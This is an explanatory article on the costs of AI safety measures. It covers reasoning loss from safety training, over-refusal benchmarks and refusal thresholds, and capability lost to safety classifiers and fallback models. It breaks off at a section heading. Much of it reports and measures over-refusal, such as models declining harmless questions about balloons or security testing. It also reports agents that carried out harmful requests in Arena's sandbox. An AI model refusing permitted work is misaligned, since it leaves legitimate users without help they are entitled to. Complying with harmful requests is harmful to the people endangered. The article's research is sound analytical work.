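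The cars have also broken traffic laws. Police in San Bruno, California, stopped one in September 2025 for an illegal U-turn. MotorBiscuit reports that federal regulators opened an investigation into Waymos that allegedly drove past stopped school buses, and that schools in Austin reported 19 violations. The more assertive programming may not have caused any of these, since a cautious car can also misread a sign or a bus.

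The evidence that assertive cars finish trips sooner is mostly anecdotal. The evidence on crashes is also weak. The insurance institute's data end in 2024, before the reported changes. In late 2025, Waymo reported that its cars had driven a total of 100 million miles without a driver and had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers. Waymo (2026) estimated in September that its cars had prevented 841 injury-causing crashes over 270 million autonomous miles.

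Neither company figure compares crash rates before and after the cars became more assertive. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because Waymo also moved into new cities and onto freeways during this period. The company could separate the effect of assertiveness by running the cautious and assertive versions of its software on the same streets in the same weeks, then comparing their trip times and crashes.

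## How much reasoning ability do language models lose in safety training?

Researchers can measure how much reasoning ability a language model loses in safety training by keeping a copy from before the training and giving both versions the same test. *SAVeR²* (2026) measures the safety tax on reasoning as the drop in score between the two, but counts any gain as a tax of zero, so averaging the tax over several tests can mislead. A model that gained 5 points on one test and lost 5 on another would have an average tax of 2.5 points, although its average score had not changed.

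### Early losses in InstructGPT

OpenAI measured such losses when it built InstructGPT from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives scores on standard language tests before and after reinforcement learning from human preferences. The results below are for the largest model, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | After human feedback | With pretraining text mixed in |
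|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (questions that often need counting or arithmetic) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English translation | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The model lost about a quarter of its SQuADv2 score and a third of its translation score. OpenAI then made the model keep practising its original task, predicting ordinary text, during the reinforcement learning. The new training maximised

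reward − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (log-probability of pretraining text)

where β and γ set the strength of each part. This recovered the whole loss on SQuADv2 and most of it on DROP and translation, and people liked the model's answers about as much as before. But it roughly doubled the training time, so OpenAI had exchanged some lost performance for extra computation. Penalising drift more heavily was not a substitute. In a smaller model, the losses remained even with β at 100 times its usual value.

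The recovery was much weaker on DROP when the prompt had no worked examples. The score fell from 27.53 to 13.08, and mixing in pretraining text raised it only to 15.23. Most of this loss probably came from an earlier stage, in which the model learned to imitate answers written by people, because a model that had gone through only that stage scored 15.79.

OpenAI put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so these losses came mostly from turning GPT-3 into an assistant, and few can have come from teaching it to refuse dangerous requests.

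### The Safety Tax study

Many newer models are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety training damages these models' reasoning ability. Their main model was s1.1-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that other researchers had made from an ordinary assistant, Qwen-32B-instruct.

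Huang and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 harmful questions in five passes. In one version, every question came with the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In the other, a long chain of thought about why the request was harmful came before the refusal. Training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors.

They then measured accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH-500). They also asked each model 1,000 new harmful questions and used another AI model to count the harmful answers.

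| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| After short refusals | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |
| After reasoned refusals | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered the model's accuracy by 30.91 points, or about half. Reasoning training had added only 22.64 points, so the model ended up less accurate than it had been before reasoning training. Training on reasoned refusals lowered accuracy by 7.09 points, or 11%, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions.

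One of the harmful questions was what the "f word" is in Spanish. The original model reasoned for more than 700 words and found the right word. After training on short refusals, it refused immediately. After training on reasoned refusals, it listed several other Spanish swear words and wrongly concluded that there was no direct equivalent beginning with f. The judge still counted this answer as harmful, so the training had made the answer wrong without producing a refusal. The question is hardly dangerous, so the percentages of harmful answers probably include some that few people would worry about.

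Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the short-refusal experiment in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, using a partly different set of tests. The score of s1.1-32B fell 21.4 points, from 68.4% to 47.0%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter version fell 39.3 points, from 57.8% to 18.5%. This is good evidence that the loss is real, although the lead researcher of *Safety Tax* also worked on the repeat.

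Huang and colleagues tried the same training on two other reasoning models made from the same assistant. Each cell gives accuracy on GPQA, then the share of harmful answers.

| Model | Before | After short refusals | After reasoned refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.56 / 50.7% | 40.40 / 6.3% | 54.55 / 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.49 / 29.5% | 34.85 / 1.2% | 41.41 / 30.5% |

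Training on short refusals lowered the scores of both the DeepSeek model and LIMO by about 15 points. When trained on refusals that included reasoning, the DeepSeek model lost 1.01 points, or two questions out of 198, but became only a little safer. LIMO lost 8.08 points with the same training and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

The paper concludes that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety in this kind of training. The LIMO result is hard to reconcile with that, because the model lost reasoning ability without becoming safer. At least in that case, the loss came from the training method, not from a trade-off with safety.

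### SafeChain's contrary result

The reasoned refusals came from a dataset called SafeChain. Its creators, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), had reported almost no loss from training on it. They gave 50,000 harmful and harmless requests to a large DeepSeek reasoning model, which answered each one five times. They kept about 40,000 requests for which all five answers were safe, and used one answer to each to train two smaller DeepSeek models. For comparison, they trained the same models on short answers that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that does not write out a chain of thought, gave to the same requests.

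| Model and training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval | Safe answers on StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, before | 81.0 | 83.4 | 39.3 | 39.0 | 36.4% |
| R1-7B, reasoned answers | 79.5 | 83.6 | 39.6 | 63.4 | 53.4% |
| R1-7B, short answers | 75.7 | 79.4 | 14.5 | 62.2 | 95.2% |
| R1-8B, before | 74.1 | 86.6 | 40.4 | 45.1 | 46.6% |
| R1-8B, reasoned answers | 74.1 | 83.2 | 40.5 | 54.9 | 62.3% |
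| R1-8B, short answers | 69.7 | 70.0 | 17.4 | 51.2 | 98.1% |

The first two tests cover mathematics and the next two cover programming. Safety training with reasoned answers left most scores roughly unchanged. The large gains on HumanEval are suspicious because training with short answers also produced them, even though it more than halved the scores on LiveCodeBench, a harder programming test. The original models probably scored badly on HumanEval for a reason unrelated to safety, such as the format of their answers.

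R1-8B's score on AIME also rose, from 16.7% to 43.3%, but AIME has only 30 problems and the model tried each one once. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) averaged eight attempts per problem and found that the same model scored 47.5% before training on SafeChain and 41.67% afterwards, so the apparent gain was probably luck. Across four tests, R1-7B's average hardly changed, while R1-8B's fell from 67.68% to 64.07%. The claim that SafeChain preserves reasoning therefore holds for R1-7B but is slightly overstated for R1-8B.

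The disagreement with *Safety Tax* is smaller than it looks. Jiang and colleagues trained DeepSeek models on text from another DeepSeek model, and the DeepSeek model in *Safety Tax* lost only about one point on GPQA when trained on the same kind of text. The larger losses in *Safety Tax* were in models outside the DeepSeek family. *Safety Tax* also used only 1,000 of SafeChain's harmful requests and left out the harmless ones, which would have kept training the model to give useful answers.

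SafeChain's filter probably matters too. It keeps a request only when all five answers are safe, which, as Lee and colleagues point out, favours requests that the model already handles well. Training on these should change the model little, which protects its reasoning but also limits how much safer it becomes. After training on SafeChain, R1-7B still gave unsafe answers to 46.6% of the harmful questions in StrongReject.

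### Why learning to refuse can damage mathematics

Learning to refuse harmful questions can make a model worse at algebra, and one explanation is forgetting. Safety training changes the same parameters that the model uses for everything else, and if the training examples contain no mathematics, nothing corrects changes that damage its mathematical ability. InstructGPT provides the best evidence for this, since training on the original task restored most of the lost scores.

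Lee and colleagues' experiments also fit this explanation. They used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. With the short refusals from *Safety Tax*, average accuracy fell from 74.47% to 74.29% for Qwen3-4B and from 67.68% to 62.94% for R1-8B. Both losses are far smaller than the 31 points that Huang and colleagues measured when they trained all the parameters. However, Qwen3-4B's safety also improved much less. Its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, another set of dangerous requests, fell only from 38.2% to 33.1%, so some of the reasoning may have survived simply because the training had less effect.

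A second possible cause of the damage is training on text unlike the model's own. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on 100, 300 and 600 short refusals, and accuracy fell from 56.6% with the smallest set to 16.4% with the largest. The trained models' answers to mathematics problems also became less similar to the original model's. This drop in similarity is weak evidence, because a model that gets more problems wrong will also write different solutions.

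Their next experiment is more convincing. They kept the number of refusals at 600 but had the model rewrite some or all of them in its own words before training on them. Accuracy was 29.0% with no rewriting and 66.4% when the model had rewritten every refusal. In the earlier experiment, accuracy was only 16.4% for what looks like the same case, 600 refusals in their original wording. But the gain from rewriting, about 37 points, is much larger than this discrepancy.

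Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and a DeepSeek model of similar size write safety training text for each other. Qwen's reasoning score fell 22.6 points when it trained on the DeepSeek model's text, but only about half a point when it trained on text it had written itself. The DeepSeek model was the weaker reasoner, which may explain part of the larger drop but not all of it, because Qwen ended up about 11 points below the DeepSeek model's own score.

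Training on unfamiliar text does not always reduce accuracy, though. Lee and colleagues measured how hard each set of training text was for Qwen3-1.7B to predict, on a scale where 1 means perfectly predictable. Qwen's own text scored 1.55, while the STAR-1 dataset, written by a larger model, scored 7.35. Qwen's accuracy was 64.87% before training on STAR-1 and 65.02% after. STAR-1 has only 1,000 examples and Lee and colleagues again used LoRA, so the training may have been too light for the mismatch to matter.

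The model may also learn to think too briefly. If every training example has a one-line thought, the model may start giving one-line thoughts to mathematics problems. This would explain why short refusals did so much more damage than reasoned ones in *Safety Tax*. It also fits Jiang and colleagues' results. After training on GPT-3.5's short answers, R1-7B lost about 5 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, but 25 on LiveCodeBench, where the problems usually need much longer thought. In both studies, however, the short and long examples came from different writers, so unfamiliar text could have caused the losses.

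Lee and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of length. They removed the reasoning from the refusals in their training text and left it in the answers to harmless requests. R1-8B's accuracy fell from 67.57% to about 64.1%, and Qwen3-0.6B's from 44.0% to 42.0%. They suggest that switching between thinking and not thinking may disrupt the model's habits, but caution that the experiment does not establish this. Counting the words a model uses on the same mathematics problems before and after safety training would test the effect of length more directly.

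The short refusals in *Safety Tax* have all these problems, since they contain no mathematics, come from another source and include hardly any thinking. Rewriting them doesn't separate the causes either, because it replaces one fixed thought with many different and probably longer ones. The result is therefore strong evidence that the wording matters, but weaker evidence about why.

### How closely the experiments resemble commercial training

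Huang and colleagues describe their procedure as a simplified version of how a developer makes a reasoning model. They did the safety training last, used only harmful questions and had the model imitate fixed answers. According to DeepSeek's account of R1, which they quote, the last stage of that model's training instead used reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and harmless while continuing to improve its reasoning. OpenAI likewise mixed other text into InstructGPT's training. The 31-point loss is therefore better evidence of how badly safety training can go wrong than of how much reasoning ability commercial models lose. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to reinforcement learning.

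In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models on AILuminate, a set of harmful requests, and judged only 2.5–4.3% of their answers unsafe. Measuring how much reasoning ability these models lost in safety training would require testing the same models without that training, which outsiders normally can't do.

Open models with published intermediate versions are easier to access, but those versions may differ in more than safety training. Latif and colleagues tested several versions of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a set of harmful requests called SORRY-Bench. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The reasoning version did so 8.9% of the time after its first stage of further training and 7.6% after its last. These stages also taught the model to follow instructions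 and to reason, so comparing its mathematics scores before and after them would not isolate the effect of safety training.

Latif and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model released in 2026. They gave it extra safety training with 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests, using a method that keeps the parameters close to their original values. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, which still left the model far from safe. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, a difference of one problem. The experiment was very small, though, with one training run and one mathematics test.

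They trained another copy with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. Its accuracy fell to 88.0%, with ten fewer problems solved than the original, and its rate of unsafe responses hardly changed, at 15.2%. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee a small loss, although the extra loss here may have come from the mixture of training requests, 800 harmful and only 200 harmless, rather than from the method.

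## How often do language models refuse requests they should answer?

Safety training can also make a language model refuse people who have a harmless reason for asking, which researchers call over-refusal. *OR-Bench* (2024) uses the common definition, in which a model over-refuses when it declines to give a helpful response even though a safe and plausible one is possible. One of its examples is a shopkeeper who asks about popular shoplifting methods to look out for them, though a thief could send the same message.

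### Refusal as a threshold

A language model usually cannot check who is asking, so it has to go by the wording of the request. It often behaves as if it estimates the probability that a request is harmful and refuses when that probability is above a threshold, though it may not calculate any such number. Lowering the threshold makes it refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones.

Where the threshold should be depends on how bad each mistake is. If answering a harmful request does damage h, and refusing a harmless one wastes a benefit b, then refusing is the better choice when

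p × h > (1 − p) × b

which is the same as p > b / (b + h). If the damage is nine times the benefit, the model should refuse when there is more than a 10% chance of harm. If the damage is 9,999 times the benefit, the threshold falls to 0.01%. A developer worried about nerve agents can therefore have a good reason to refuse questions that are almost certainly innocent. But h only counts damage that a refusal would prevent. If the answer is in any library, refusing prevents very little, and the threshold should be higher.

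Because harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a model refuses can be harmless, even if the model is accurate. Suppose a model receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful and 99,900 are harmless. The refusal rates in this table are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any model.

| Threshold | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmless refusals for each harmful one |
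|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 100 (0.1%) | 1.4 |
| Middle | 95 | 999 (1%) | 10.5 |
| Low | 99 | 4,995 (5%) | 50 |

At the middle threshold, the false positive rate is only 1%, but the model still refuses about ten harmless requests for each harmful one. Lowering the threshold further makes it refuse four more harmful requests and 3,996 more harmless ones, or about 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. That may still be worthwhile if each of the four could lead to many deaths, but not if they would cause only minor harm.

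The ratio is very different where harmful requests are common. If 1 request in 10 were harmful, the middle threshold would block more than ten harmful requests for every harmless one.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and the real share of requests that a model should refuse is hard to measure. Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, picked 735 such requests from 180,000 real conversations, according to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is about 4 in 1,000. But Arena was looking for test material, not measuring a rate, and people who visit a site for comparing models may ask stranger things than people at work.

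### Tests made of harmless questions

*XSTest* (2023), by Röttger and colleagues, was an early test for over-refusal. It includes both safe questions that superficially resemble unsafe ones and questions that are unsafe, so a model cannot do well by answering everything. Several leading models of the time refused a substantial number of the safe questions, which Röttger and colleagues attributed to oversensitivity to particular words and phrases. The models could also be inconsistent. One version of Meta's Llama 2 explained how to blow up a balloon or hammer in a tack, while another did not answer these questions, and its response described them as "not meaningful".

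Refusals of this kind come from flaws in the method and have little to do with a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Refusing to discuss balloons makes nobody safer, and a model that understood the sentence could avoid it. The shopkeeper's question is different, because a model could understand it and still not know whether a shopkeeper or a thief was asking.

XSTest has since become so easy that it no longer separates good models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which collects 81 models' answers to the test's 450 questions, marks the test as saturated.

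Later tests are larger and harder. The full OR-Bench collection has about 80,000 automatically generated prompts. *FalseReject* (2025) has 16,000 queries in 44 categories that look toxic but have a safe answer. AI agents worked against each other to write them, which made the queries harder and more varied than those in earlier collections. *FalseReject* tested 29 models and found that current ones often refused needlessly.

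FalseReject also includes training examples that show a model how to consider a question's context. Ordinary models trained on these refused far fewer harmless queries, and reasoning models became considerably safer, without any loss of general language ability. If better examples can reduce over-refusal, some of the over-refusal in the original models was also a method cost.

### What each test counts as a refusal

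A measured refusal rate depends on how answers are classified. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page covers a small version of the test, in which each of 26 models gets 150 harmless and 150 toxic prompts. A program searches each answer for typical refusal phrases. This costs little and gives the same result every time, but the program might count "I can't recommend mixing those cleaners, because they give off chlorine" as a refusal, although it tells the person what they need to know, or count a page of moral advice that never gets to the question as an answer. In the original XSTest study, two human raters and GPT-4 graded the answers on a four-level scale.

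Tests this small can also miss a low refusal rate. A model that refuses 2% of these harmless prompts has about a 5% chance of refusing none of the 150. In the 100,000 requests above, a 2% rate would mean nearly 2,000 needless refusals.

Refusals are even harder to count when the model is an agent that can use tools. Arena ran its 735 dangerous requests on 15 open models in an offline sandbox, and other models judged whether each agent had actually helped. On average, the agents carried out about 15% of the requests. But in 29.5% of cases, 凤凰网科技 reports, the agent used a tool before refusing. Someone who read only the final message would take these for ordinary refusals. The test has no harmless requests, so the safest model on Arena's list, which complied only 3.6% of the time, could also refuse the most legitimate work.

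### Over-refusal in current models

Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026 that covers both harmful and harmless requests. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that a model that refused everything would come first if only refusals of harmful requests counted. The Index therefore averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, with more weight on the refusals. It draws on five tests, including a version of OR-Bench and a new test of whether models still refuse when someone tries common tricks.

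The combined score is useful for choosing a model, but it can hide a lot of over-refusal. For example, if refusing harmful requests counted twice as much as answering harmless ones, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 81% of harmless ones would score (2 × 99 + 81) / 3 = 93. A model that managed 93% on both would get the same score, even though the first model refuses harmless requests almost three times as often.

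The Index is also limited to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgement, such as manipulation, and those that depend heavily on context, such as data privacy. Models probably have the most trouble telling harmless requests from harmful ones on those subjects, so over-refusal may be more common there than the Index suggests. The Index tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs open models without safety classifiers, so a difference between the two groups may not come from the models themselves.

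Developers report their own results in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and is also more helpful with legitimate ones, as it is less likely to refuse harmless requests or add excessive or judgemental caveats. The model must have become better at telling the two kinds of request apart or at finding safe ways to answer, because changing its threshold for refusal could not by itself improve both measures.

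Anthropic (2026) reports "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on requests related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias. In Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, its programming tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. This looks like the result of a lower threshold for refusing.

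Developers sometimes move the threshold for refusing requests late in a model's development. OpenAI adjusted where GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol refuse high-risk requests after it found that the models had become easier to trick into giving harmful help (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The change presumably made the models more cautious, and if so, they will have refused some harmless requests that they would have answered had they been harder to trick.

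### Why rates are higher in tests than in ordinary use

Most people ask a chatbot for help with an email or a recipe, and hardly any model refuses those. The tests leave such requests out because they would reveal nothing. Suppose 2% of harmless requests are as awkward as the ones in a test, and a model refuses 20% of these and 0.05% of the rest. The test will show an over-refusal rate of 20%. The rate across all harmless requests will be

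0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.05% = 0.45%

or about 1 in 220. Neither figure is wrong, but the first says little about how often an ordinary user will meet a refusal.

Tests are often deliberately biased toward prompts that models handle badly. OR-Bench uses a method designed to produce prompts that provoke refusals. OpenAI built its main safety tests around conversations that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

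Testing a newer model on an older model's mistakes also exaggerates the newer model's improvement, because the older model would have avoided some of those mistakes on a second try. Arena's results show how much responses can vary between tries, at least for harmful requests. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the most compliant model, carried out 44.2% of them on an average try and 68.3% at least once in five tries. The second figure would also have been 44.2% if the model had treated each request the same way every time, and 95% if every try had been independent with the same odds. This suggests that many requests get a consistent response, but a good number are close enough to the threshold for refusal that the response varies.

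### Safe completions

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a training method meant to avoid the choice between answering and refusing. It had previously trained models to judge the intention behind a request and then comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the new method, which evaluates the model's answer instead. The model first learns from examples of reasoning about OpenAI's written safety rules. Reinforcement learning then rewards helpfulness and penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity. It also rewards indirect help, such as suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal.

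Suppose someone asks how burglars get through patio doors. In a simplified version of the scheme, the reward could be the answer's helpfulness minus twice the severity of any unsafe content, each scored from 0 to 10.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Severity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step-by-step instructions for forcing the door | 9 | 6 | −3 |
| The door's weak points and how to secure them | 7 | 1 | 5 |

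A model that can only comply or refuse has to guess whether the user is a homeowner or a burglar. If it can also give a partial answer, a wrong guess does less harm, because a homeowner still gets most of what they wanted and a burglar gets little instead of full instructions.

OpenAI compared models trained in the two ways in controlled experiments, and also compared GPT-5, which had the new training, with its earlier model o3. The new training improved safety on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and the remaining unsafe answers were less serious. Helpfulness rose substantially, and both human and automated judges preferred the new models' answers. The controlled experiments are better evidence because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, and OpenAI describes it as more useful in general. OpenAI used the new training in all its GPT-5 models.

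Safe completions also make over-refusal harder to measure. If a toxicologist needs an exact lethal dose and receives an overview of poison safety, the model has not refused in the usual sense. A program that looks for refusal phrases would count this as an improvement over "I can't help with that", although the toxicologist is hardly better off. Tests of these models need to check whether the answer was useful.

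*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, steering the model towards explaining its refusals and offering constructive alternatives without moving the boundary between answering and refusing. This makes refusals more useful, but should not make them less frequent.

### Who gets refused

An average refusal rate doesn't show how refusals are distributed among users. Suppose a model refuses 5% of harmless questions about hacking. Someone who asks one such question a month will be refused about once every 20 months. A security tester who asks 40 a day will be refused twice a day on average, with an 87% chance of at least one refusal on any given day. A rate that most users would never notice can therefore make the model irritating or useless for people whose job is to prevent hacking.

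The strongest recent evidence, including Sonnet 5's refusals, comes from security work. OpenAI says that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and that they can hinder harmless users. Some of the blocked activity may itself be harmless. If the earlier safeguards already caught more than a tenth of the actually harmful activity, a tenfold increase in blocking must include a larger share of harmless work, unless attacks have become much more common. OpenAI lets users retry blocked requests on a less capable model.

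*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI. Fable 5's refusals in these subjects come largely from separate filters rather than its safety training.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be more conservative with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, which lowers the threshold for refusing them. This has a sound statistical basis. Suppose someone planning harm is 20 times as likely to make a certain request as someone who isn't. If 1 in 1,000 users is planning harm, the chance that the request is harmful is about 2%. If 1 in 20 flagged users is planning harm, the chance for a request from that group is about 51%. But 19 in 20 flagged users in this example are not planning harm, and they get stricter treatment on every sensitive question they ask.

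Astra applies tighter limits on subjects such as sexual content and eating disorders when OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18. Teenagers are meant to get less help on these subjects, but when the system mistakes an adult for a teenager, the same limits cause over-refusal. A test that sends every question from an ordinary adult account would miss these refusals.

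## How much does a model lose when safety filters are placed in front of it?

A developer can add a safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Unlike safety training, this leaves the original model unchanged, so the loss in capability is easier to measure. The developer can switch the classifier off and test the same model again.

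Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos have the same parameters but different safety filters. Fable, which anyone can use, has strict classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects. Anthropic relaxes some of these classifiers in Mythos, which it offers only to people and organisations it has vetted.

Comparing Fable with Mythos is close to a controlled experiment, because the same model answers in both cases when Fable's classifiers let a request through. Apart from chance, any difference between the two scores therefore comes from the requests the classifiers block. The main weakness is that outsiders cannot freely test Mythos, so the direct comparisons come from Anthropic. Anthropic has also changed the classifiers several times, so each comparison applies to only one version of them.

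### Classifiers, fallback and refusal

In version 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, the cybersecurity filter works in two stages. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a probe first reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A language model trained for the purpose then examines the flagged conversations, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block. Most traffic never reaches the second model, which presumably lowers running costs. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks written by automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these make widespread abuse possible.

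When a filter blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model answers instead, which is called fallback. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic said the app would tell users whenever it answered. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal unless they switch fallback on, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. With OpenAI's filters, users have to request a weaker model themselves.

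At launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Anthropic argues that blocking distillation improves safety because a copy might be released without safeguards. But it also protects Anthropic's business, so any capability lost this way is only partly due to safety.

### Calculating the loss

Let q be the share of tasks that the filter blocks. On those tasks, let m be the average score the model would have earned without the filter, and f the average score of the fallback model. The filter has no effect on the other tasks, so

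loss with fallback = q × (m − f)

loss if refusals count as zero = q × m

Suppose a filter blocks 8% of tasks, and the main model would have solved 75% of these and a fallback model 60%. If the fallback model handles the blocked tasks, the loss is 0.08 × (75 − 60) = 1.2 points. If refusals count as zero, the same filter produces a loss of 0.08 × 75 = 6 points, which is five times as large.

Testers rarely publish separate scores for the blocked tasks, and using each model's overall score for m and f instead can greatly underestimate the loss. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, a gap of 5.3 points. Digital Applied (2026) reports from Anthropic's system card that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered the filter and fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. The predicted loss is therefore 0.209 × 5.3, or about 1.1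 points. The measured loss was 3.7 points, more than three times as much.

One possible reason is that the filter tended to block tasks on which Mythos had an unusually large lead. Opus may also do worse when it takes over another model's half-finished work, and some of the difference may be chance. Even so, fallback prevented most of the possible loss, which would have been about 18 points if every blocked attempt had counted as a failure.

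The filter lowered scores much less on other tests. The scores below are from a comparison by R&D World (2026), based on Anthropic's system card. In the first two tests, the model fixes problems in real software, and in OSWorld-Verified it operates a desktop computer.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Points lost | Share of Mythos's lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 | 0.3 | 3% |
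| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 | 0.5 | 7% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 | 3.7 | 70% |

The last column compares the loss with the new model's improvement over Opus 4.8. Users got nearly all of that improvement on SWE-bench Pro but less than a third of it on Terminal-Bench.

The loss is far larger in subjects the filter is meant to block. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Vellum reports scores of 78.0% for Mythos 5 and 40.0% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because the classifiers pass those tasks to Opus 4.8. The filter therefore removes roughly 38 points of ability on this test, which Anthropic intended except when the person asking is defending a system.

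### What outside testers found at the June launch

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Outside testers, who had no access to Mythos, triggered them more often. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. It counted the fallback answers in the score, and the two models combined ranked first with 64.9, about 3.5% ahead of Opus 4.8. If the blocked tasks were typical of the index, the filter lowered the score by at most about 0.3 points. The loss could be larger if the new model's lead was bigger in science than in other areas.

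Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with fallback and one that counted each refusal as a failure.

| Test | With fallback | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond when the scoring rule stopped counting answers that Opus 4.8 gave in its place. Its score dropped by 37.62 points, which is the share of all questions that Opus had answered correctly for it. The filter must therefore have blocked at least 38% of the questions, or about 40% if Opus answered 93% of the blocked questions correctly. The overall index hardly changed, presumably because few of its tasks involve the blocked subjects.

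The difference between the two scores measures how much accuracy fallback saves, but neither score shows the loss relative to Mythos. A perfect score is 100%, so with fallback the filter lowered the GPQA Diamond score by at most 6.82 points. Users of Anthropic's apps lost at most a little accuracy, while developers who had not switched on fallback got no answer to two in five questions.

The results of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, are harder to interpret. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks that the filter diverted to Opus 4.8. This 5.2-point difference doesn't measure the loss from the filter, because the diverted tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest.

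The reported share of blocked tasks does not fit these scores either. The testers said Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, which would give an overall pass rate of 21.0%. The actual rate was 22.0%, which implies that the filter diverted only about 15%, so the 35% probably measures something else.

Some of the testers' problems do not appear in any score. Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. Anthropic also keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days to help it detect attacks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which has a private set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on those terms. A company with confidential documents might decline to use Fable for the same reason, and would then lose all of the model's capability.

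*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* concludes that Anthropic's safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable's capabilities directly. That is true of the underlying model, at least for outsiders. But the blended score is more useful to people choosing a product, if the tester sets up fallback the same way they will.

### Why the share blocked depends on the unit

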